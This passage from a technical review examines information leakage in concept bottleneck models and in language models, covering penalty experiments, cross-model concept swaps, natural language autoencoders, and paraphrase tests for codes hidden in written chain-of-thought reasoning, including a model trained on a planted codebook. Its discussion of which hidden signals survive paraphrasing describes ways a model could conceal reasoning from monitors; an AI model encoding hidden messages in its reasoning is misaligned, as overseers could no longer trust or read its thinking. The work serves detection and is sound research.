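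The table compares three penalty strengths. "Leak" is the share of uncertainty that the layer removes beyond what the true concepts remove, the same measure used earlier for withheld attributes related to the task.

| Model | MPI3D: leak | MPI3D: task accuracy | Shapes3D: leak | Shapes3D: task accuracy | Birds: leak | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
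| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The result for the weak penalty on Shapes3D is misleading. Probes for wall and floor colours found almost nothing in the layer, yet the head named every shape correctly, compared with only 30% for the strongly penalised model. The head needed only the shape, which the layer probably encoded more directly than the colours.

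On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, even the strong penalty reduced the leak only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that removing the leak completely on varied images depends on the encoder's capacity. Concept mistakes may also explain much of the remaining leak. The models predicted about 85% of the 64 concepts correctly, which means roughly ten mistakes per image, and the pattern of these mistakes can reveal other attributes.

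The penalty lowered concept accuracy by at most half a percentage point on the three sets of photographs tested. Correcting a concept is also simpler than in an ordinary logit CBM, because the user can enter 3 or −3 instead of a percentile. On CIFAR-10 and the birds, the ordinary CBM's error could rise when the testers replaced many concepts, while the weak and medium penalties gave the best results. On the photographs of animals, where every model leaked little, the methods performed almost equally.

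### Using the predictor as a test

A tester can also use the same kind of predictor on a finished model. The tester computes each unit's average output for each reading, replaces the outputs with these averages, and runs the frozen head on them, followed by a retrained head.

The size of the unpredicted part is a poor substitute for this comparison. In the running example, the averages (0.85 for a true concept and 0.15 for a false one) explain 98% of the variance in the unit's output, but the remaining 2% contains the entire task label. Conversely, a unit's output can vary a lot without giving the head any useful information.

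If the encoder adds noise, the average divergence on new data also gives an upper limit on the layer's surplus information about the input, apart from sampling error. This is useful because the difference between two classifiers' log-losses can't give such a limit. But the limit becomes very loose when the encoder makes mistakes. A unit at −3 instead of 3 adds ½ × 6² = 18 nats, or 26 bits, to the divergence for that image. With 3% of concept values wrong, the limit would be about 0.8 bits per unit even if the units encoded nothing else. Predicting each value from the model's own reading instead of the true label removes these mistakes from the total, but also hides any information encoded in them.

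### Swapping concept values between models

A second model can stand in for an independent reader. If two models share only the meanings of their named concepts, one model's head should be unable to use extra information hidden in the other's concept values. The informal bird study that kept each photograph's own labels tested this by feeding concept values from one jointly trained model into another's head.

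Most of the surplus remained when the author exchanged concept values between the two models. Both models started from the same ImageNet-pretrained network but had fresh concept units and heads. They learned to add task information to the concept layer in very similar ways and at similar speeds. The accuracy curves barely changed when the random exchanges began during training. Adding dropout to one model lowered the accuracy after a swap, but the accuracy stayed far above that of a sequential model.

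The code was less stable when the two models used different concept weights. On training photographs, accuracy after a swap declined gradually as the weights moved apart. However, the sequential model's head did better on the joint models' concept values, which it had never trained on, than on those of its own encoder, so an ordinary head could already use some of the surplus. This may be because joint training moved noisy attribute predictions closer to what is typical of the species.

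Swaps between networks trained from scratch did not preserve the surplus in this way, which suggests that the shared code came from shared pretraining. But the networks trained from scratch were also much less accurate, so the comparison is weak evidence about accurate networks that do not share pretraining.

In the running example, if both encoders lower their confidence when h = 1, either head works perfectly with either encoder, so the swap does not expose the code. If the second encoder instead lowers its confidence when h = 0, the first head gets every label wrong after the swap. A large drop in score can therefore expose a private code, but an unchanged score does not rule out a shared one.

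A two-layer classifier could still identify which of two models had produced a vector, with 82% to 98% accuracy. Even when the two models had the same concept weight, it reached 98.1% with dropout and 82.3% without. A head trained on vectors from several models could therefore learn a separate rule for each model. Training on such mixtures gave no better combination of task accuracy and performance on true concept values than training on vectors from a single model.

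A similar classifier can check a rebuilder by trying to distinguish original encodings from rebuilt ones. If it can't, unfamiliar values probably didn't cause any loss of accuracy. In the running example, random draws preserve the distribution of outputs exactly, so the classifier would be right only half the time, yet the test still detects the leak.

The study also found that joint and sequential predictions differed most for concepts whose labels rarely vary, although the strength of this relation depended on the model. These units are a sensible place to start because their readings are almost always the same, so rebuilding them removes nearly all the variation that could carry unintended information.

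A rebuilder that receives only yes-or-no readings cannot restore information that the readings lack, whatever it has learned. A richer reading increases the risk that hidden information gets through. If the display includes the model's confidence, for example, the reading might be "black wing, 90%" or "black wing, 80%". A person takes both to mean a black wing, but the rebuilder returns 0.9 or 0.8, so a bit hidden in that difference reaches the head. A rebuilder that shares the encoder's learned patterns can also pass on less obvious differences, so one with different pretraining is a better choice.

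### Descriptions that another network can decode

Text is a much richer reading than a list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use it to describe activations, the vectors of numbers inside a language model. One network, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation h. Another, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two,

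E‖h − ĥ‖²,

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. The systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score does not establish that the readable meaning carried the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. To keep the descriptions readable, they train first on text summaries and add a penalty during later training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) likewise states that training favours an explanation if the reconstructor can use it to reduce the error.

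*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a system can reconstruct activations well from descriptions whose claims are almost all implausible. The paper describes two systems trained on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The first system's initial descriptions were ordinary guesses about the text that the model was processing, while the second's were deliberately false. After full training, the first system explained 70% of the variance in the activations and the second 68%. Yet another language model, which compared the descriptions with the text, judged 99.3% of the second system's claims implausible. Even in the first system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reconstruction training.

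This could happen without an elaborate code. The false descriptions usually still quoted the text's last word correctly, and a system trained only on each description's final paragraph, which covers that word, explained 67% of the variance. Alternatively, the false claims may differ systematically between texts in a way that the reconstructor learns to decode. In either case, the reconstruction score would look normal, but a reader who believed most of the claims would be misled.

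There is also evidence that some readable content matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description suggesting that a model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit" and replaced the references to a rabbit with references to a mouse. They rebuilt an activation from each version and used the difference between the two to alter the model's state. When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit" and often chose "mouse" or "house", although this worked only about half the time. This test is more informative than the reconstruction score because it shows how changing the description's meaning affects the model's behaviour.

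*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a verbalizer and reconstructor trained for one model also work on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in variance explained. This transfer may depend on the models' shared origin, so it doesn't show that an unrelated model would interpret the text the same way. A tester can have an unrelated model reword the description before the reconstructor receives it, and measure how much the reconstruction worsens.

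### Rewording written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The text is readable, but the model could also use details such as punctuation, word choice or list style to carry information that a person would overlook. Testers can apply the reconstruction test to this text by having a language model reword the reasoning without changing its content, then checking whether the tested model still reaches the same answer.

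Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model reworded the beginning of its own reasoning without access to the question, which made the model less likely to steer the text towards the right answer. It then received the question again, continued from the reworded text and answered. The researchers reworded only the beginning because the last sentences usually state the answer, which would survive any rewording.

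Accuracy barely changed for almost all tasks and lengths of reworded text. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the particular phrasing was unlikely to explain the benefit of written reasoning. But the experiment doesn't rule out a code. The model reworded its own text and could have kept a code in it, or it could have recreated one when it wrote the rest of the reasoning.

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) used training to test a more recent reasoning model. The researchers took 10,000 correct solutions to mathematical problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. They then trained one copy of the base model, the version before reasoning training, on the original solutions and another on the reworded ones. The two models had very similar accuracy on the MATH benchmark. This resembles retraining the head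 after a substitution, since the model can adapt to the new wording.

The experimenters chose this design because rewording during use can cause false alarms. In exploratory tests, asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks lowered accuracy by 7%, even without any rewording. Training does not remove the problem completely. When the researchers reworded solutions in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, accuracy was lower, especially for smaller models. A tester who used only that version might have attributed the drop to the loss of a hidden code when awkward text had caused it.

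Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, tried the test on models with a known code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on reasoning in which a fixed codebook replaced numerals and important words. The three tasks involved binary strings, calendar dates and areas in a grid. GPT-4o-mini then reworded the reasoning, and the researchers computed

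Para = (log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig),

where p_orig is the probability of the model's answer after the original reasoning and p_para its probability after the reworded version. A score near 0 means that the wording made little difference, and a score near −1 means that the answer became far less likely.

The score distinguished the coded models from normal ones, but the signal was clearest early in training and faded later, especially on the grid task. Someone who tested only the final model could miss a code that an earlier test would have detected. The planted code was also unusually obvious, because it changed the vocabulary and the prompt listed the codebook. The experiment does not show how well the score would detect a code hidden in ordinary prose.

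The formula can also exaggerate small changes when the model is very confident. The score is −0.91 when the probability of the answer falls from 90% to 10%, and still −0.83 when it falls only from 99% to 90%. A tester should therefore report the probabilities or the change in accuracy next to the score.

### Why unchanged answers can be misleading

A close paraphrase will keep the order of a model's steps and its choice of examples, along with any information encoded in them. The paraphraser used by Liu and colleagues also kept the text about the same length, so information encoded in the length could survive. Anthropic acknowledges that a paraphrase might change the text too little or in a reversible way, and tried to reduce this risk with random sampling and rules for standard formatting.

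Unintended information may also survive paraphrasing if the paraphraser comes from the same family as the tested model, since the related bird models easily read each other's surplus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may share some stylistic associations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although nobody has shown that this affected the result. Liu and colleagues used paraphrasers from outside the tested model's family and got similar scores with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Similar scores from several unrelated paraphrasers make it less likely that shared stylistic associations explain the result.

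Even if the rewording destroys only part of the code, the test can still limit how large the code's benefit could be, provided the tester can estimate how much is destroyed. If the rewording removes at least a fifth of the benefit, the full benefit is at most five times the measured drop, so a one-point drop would mean a benefit of up to five points. Sampling error widens this range. With 1,500 answers from each of two models, the difference in accuracy can have a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so a small measured gap does not rule out a moderate contribution from hidden information.

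Rewording can also leave the answers unchanged because the model did not need the text. In Lanham and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on easy science questions was 96% both with and without written reasoning, so rewording the reasoning could hardly have lowered it, whatever the text contained. On three of the eight tasks, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. The algebra problems were a better test because reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and changed more than 60% of the answers.

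A tester can check whether a model needs its reasoning by removing the reasoning or replacing it with irrelevant text. Anthropic trained models to leave the reasoning empty or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly on MATH, so the content of the reasoning was necessary there. Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which a small model scored below 20% without reasoning and above 90% with it. They also computed a necessity score by comparing the answer's probability with and without the reasoning. If that score is near zero, finding that the answer stays the same after the reasoning is reworded provides almost no evidence about whether the reasoning contains a hidden code.

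## Results when several tests are run on the same models

Most of the experiments described so far applied only one or two tests to each model, so they show little about how often the tests agree. Parisini and colleagues computed the CTL, ICL, OIS and NIS on the same trained models and compared each with the intervention score, which is the difference in performance between a new head and the model's own head on the true concepts.

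### Equal accuracy, different responses to correction

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost the same concept accuracy and task accuracy. In three of these pairs, the two models' intervention scores differed by 13.9, 30.1 and 67.4 percentage points. The CTL and ICL distinguished the models in these pairs, but the OIS did not.

The scores also gave conflicting results for models with hard concepts. The CTL and ICL stayed near zero, as Parisini and colleagues expected, since they consider these models free of leakage by construction, but the OIS did not. Ordinary errors in the concept values are enough to explain the higher OIS, because only the OIS counts missing information as impurity. For example, with four independent concepts and random errors in 10% of the values, a hard layer without leakage has an OIS of 0.1.

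A score near zero is still weak evidence that a hard layer contains no code. In the earlier watermark example, two of the 112 units switch on together whenever the photograph has a watermark. If the task were to detect the watermark, each of those two units would have a CTL of 0.17, but the average over all 112 units would be 0.003.

Parisini and colleagues also calculated how strongly each score correlated with the intervention score on each dataset. An earlier version of their paper covered six datasets, and the later version adds the bird photographs and HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images.

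| Score | Correlation, six datasets | Correlation, eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| ICL | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.41 to 0.86 |
| OIS | 0.27 to 0.82 | −0.06 to 0.82 |

The lower ends of all three ranges fell, presumably because of the added datasets. The OIS was almost unrelated to the intervention score on at least one dataset. The NIS tended to move in the wrong direction.

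Parisini and colleagues claim that the CTL and ICL strongly predict behaviour under correction. The upper ends of the ranges support this better than the lower ends. Squaring a linear correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, which is 71% for a correlation of 0.84 but only 24% for 0.49.

### The trouble with the yardstick

The intervention score can miss leaks and give false alarms. Some of the CEMs that Parisini and colleagues tested leaked but had intervention scores of about zero.

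Agreement with a reference score, such as the intervention score, can't show that another score detects the leaks the reference misses. The worse of two scores can even agree with the reference more closely. Suppose a third of the models are clean, a third have a leak that the intervention score detects, and a third have a leak that it misses. If every score is 1 when it detects a leak and 0 otherwise, a score that misses the same leaks as the intervention score has a correlation of 1 with it, while a score that detects every leak has a correlation of only 0.5.

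A correlation can also come from a shared cause. In jointly trained models, for example, lowering the concept weight λ can increase leakage and also make the concept values less like the true labels. This mismatch with the labels can raise the intervention score even without leakage. The matched pairs are better evidence for the CTL and ICL than the correlations are, because differences in accuracy can't explain the matched-pair results.

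The conditional measure from *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* would do badly in this comparison for a different reason. In datasets that Parisini and colleagues used, the true concepts determine the label, so the measure would be about zero for every model. Yet some of these models did badly when given the true concepts, because their heads had learned to use something else.

The two measures tend to work on different kinds of datasets. The intervention score can be high only if a new head can predict the label well from the true concepts, while the conditional measure can be high only if the true concepts leave much uncertainty about the label. The table compares four of the artificial models used earlier, assuming perfect estimates and sufficiently flexible probes. In all four, the confidence of one or two units reveals the label completely.

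| Model | Intervention score | Conditional measure | CTL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit, not a named concept | 0 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden bit, named, but its own unit is constant | 50 points | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Stamp on every x-ray with a bone spur | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| XOR code across two units | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the head reads the hidden bit from the other concept's unit and doesn't use the constant unit, so it can't use the true value when a tester supplies it. None of the four tests detects every leak, but the CTL and the conditional measure together do. The intervention score and the OIS agree on the first and last models, but both are wrong. These examples were built to expose blind spots, so they don't show how common each kind of leak is in trained models.

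*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares the CTL and ICL with a model's error in detecting each concept, sorting the concepts into three tiers by this error. Detection error doesn't depend on how the head responds to corrections, but the CTL can miss a leak in a badly detected concept, so the two measures aren't independent. If the CTL were lowest for the worst-detected concepts, that alone wouldn't show that their units leaked least.

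### Four architectures on one task

*Measuring What Matters*, a benchmark from June 2026, avoids some of these problems by using artificial data with a known missing concept. Models classify pictures of fictional robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" from their body parts, and pointy feet count most towards being a Glorp. The feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but the training images contain only six of them. In the version used to measure leakage, the 12 concepts include one for each of those six shapes but none for "pointy".

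The test images contain all ten shapes equally often. For the 40% of robots with an unfamiliar shape, every foot concept is false, so the correct concept values don't reveal whether the feet are pointy, and any information about this in the concept layer is surplus.

The benchmark compares an ordinary CBM and a CEM with two other designs. ProbCBM represents concepts as probability distributions over vectors, and ECBM, an energy-based model, learns to detect concepts and predict the label together. The paper computes the CTL and ICL for each model and runs two substitution tests on robots whose predictions seem likely to change after a correction. One test supplies the true concept labels, and the other supplies the model's own concept predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy on those robots.

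| Model | CTL | ICL | Own answers | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The leakage scores come from a single training run of each model, so the small difference between the CEM and ProbCBM may be due to chance. ECBM's task accuracy gives some idea of how much runs can vary. Before any corrections, it averaged 74.0% over ten runs with a standard error of 3.2 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs. The paper says the scores measure "predicted concepts", which for a CEM could mean either the displayed probabilities or the vectors that reach the head. If the scores used the vectors, the CEM's scores aren't directly comparable with the CBM's.

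The ordinary CBM had a positive CTL, but rounding its concept predictions did not change its performance. Its head was trained on true concept labels, so it was never trained to use extra information in the predictions. A change of exactly zero also suggests that the head already receives rounded values. The extra information may have arisen because a unit trained to detect one pointy foot also responds slightly to other pointy feet. Estimation error could also account for some of the CTL score.

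The own-answers test helps to explain the CEM's result with true labels. Replacing the CEM's usual representation with its own concept answers lowered accuracy by 18.0 points, while replacing it with the true values raised accuracy by 9.3 points. Accuracy was therefore 27.3 points higher with the true values than with the model's own answers, almost the same as the CBM's difference of 27.7 points. The gain from correct values more than offset the loss from replacing the representation, so the true-label result alone resembled that of a clean model.

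That drop in performance may not all be due to leakage. The test selects robots whose concepts the model predicts with low confidence, and rounding removes legitimate uncertainty along with any leaked information. For example, the image models detect knees no better than chance, so rounding replaces legitimate uncertainty with an answer that is wrong half the time.

### Information that the CEM holds but barely uses

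*Measuring What Matters* also probes the CEM for the missing concept. The researchers trained a logistic regression on robots with unfamiliar feet to predict from the six foot vectors whether the feet were pointy. On other robots with unfamiliar feet, it was right at least 99.4% of the time in each of four training runs.

The researchers then trained the same type of probe on the training robots and tested it on robots with unfamiliar feet. Its accuracy was 89.9%, 57.6%, 29.6% and 47.5% in the four runs. Guessing would give 50%, and in the third run the probe usually chose the wrong foot shape. Information about foot shape was present in every run, but often in a form that a probe trained on familiar robots couldn't read.

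The CEM's own head had the same difficulty. For familiar feet, its score for "Glorp" averaged 7.6 to 13.3 higher when the feet were pointy. For unfamiliar feet, the difference was 7.7 in the first run but only 0.1 to 1.6 in the other three. Because the tests measure different things, a tester who used only the first probe would report a severe leak, while one who measured only the head's response would report almost none in the third run. If the developers retrained the head on robots with all ten foot shapes, it could probably start using the information immediately.

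### A model that bypasses its concepts

ECBM has by far the lowest CTL and ICL of the four models. Before anyone corrects a concept, however, it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concept values, so its leakage scores measure the contents of a layer that has almost no part in the prediction. The low scores therefore don't show that ECBM is the most transparent of the four.

ECBM combines three terms, which link the image to the label, the image to the concepts, and the concepts to the label. Their weights are 1, 1 and 0.01 for an ordinary prediction. After a correction, the weights are 0, 0 and 3, so the prediction depends only on the concepts.

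Such a model has little need to put extra information about the label in its concept units, because it can get that information from the image by a separate path. The scores near zero may therefore be accurate for the concept values, but someone who looks at a robot's 12 predicted concepts still can't see what the label prediction is based on.

Another experiment confirms that ECBM doesn't need its concepts to predict the label. When the researchers retrained it without the two concept terms in its loss, accuracy before correction rose in all four training runs, by 8 points on average. They conclude that learning an incomplete set of concepts made the shared image encoding less informative about the label.

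The bypass does affect the own-answers test. On the concept set in the table, ECBM lost 6.0 points even though its rounded concept values didn't change. When CLIP labelled the concepts, ECBM lost 44.5 points, about as much as the 43.2 it lost with true labels. These drops don't show that the concept units leak, because the substitution also switches the model from one route to the other.

A tester can find a bypass directly by changing the concept values while leaving the model's ordinary settings in place. If the prediction hardly changes, the concept layer isn't a bottleneck. Training a classifier to predict the model's output from its displayed concept values would also reveal a bypass, since two robots with the same concept values could receive different labels.

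### Skin lesions and birds

The researchers ran a smaller check on two real datasets. Derm7pt contains images of skin lesions with seven concepts labelled by clinicians. The bird data covered only the first 25 species and used all 312 attributes as labelled for each photograph. On each dataset, they compared a CBM trained on human concept labels with a label-free CBM, which gets its concept labels from CLIP. "A few corrected" means that up to two concepts were corrected per image for the lesions and up to ten for the birds.

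| Data and concept labels | None corrected | A few corrected | All corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions, human | 69.0% | 73.6% | 83.8% |
| Lesions, CLIP | 69.7% | 60.0% | 68.8% |
| Birds, human | 39.6% | 42.5% | 70.6% |
| Birds, CLIP | 84.8% | 83.3% | 44.5% |

The label-free bird model was right 84.8% of the time before any correction, while the model trained on human labels reached only 70.6% even with corrected concepts. The label-free model's concept values therefore probably carried information about the species that the human labels lack. Some of this information could be legitimate, because the labels for individual photographs contain many mistakes. After correction, the label-free model's accuracy was 44.5%, 26 points below that of the model trained on human labels. This difference is only a rough intervention score, because the bird results come from one training run and the test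 corrects only images where a correction seems likely to matter.

On the lesions, the label-free model ended only 0.9 points below its starting accuracy, so comparing the two ends of its curve shows almost no harm. The same rough intervention score, 15 points, does show a problem, since the model trained on human labels reached 83.8%. Neither figure captures the 9.7-point drop after up to two corrections. Verghese and colleagues distinguish this partial harm from endpoint harm. The distinction also matters for the comparisons by Parisini and colleagues, because their measure uses only the endpoint, while a clinician would probably correct only one or two concepts.
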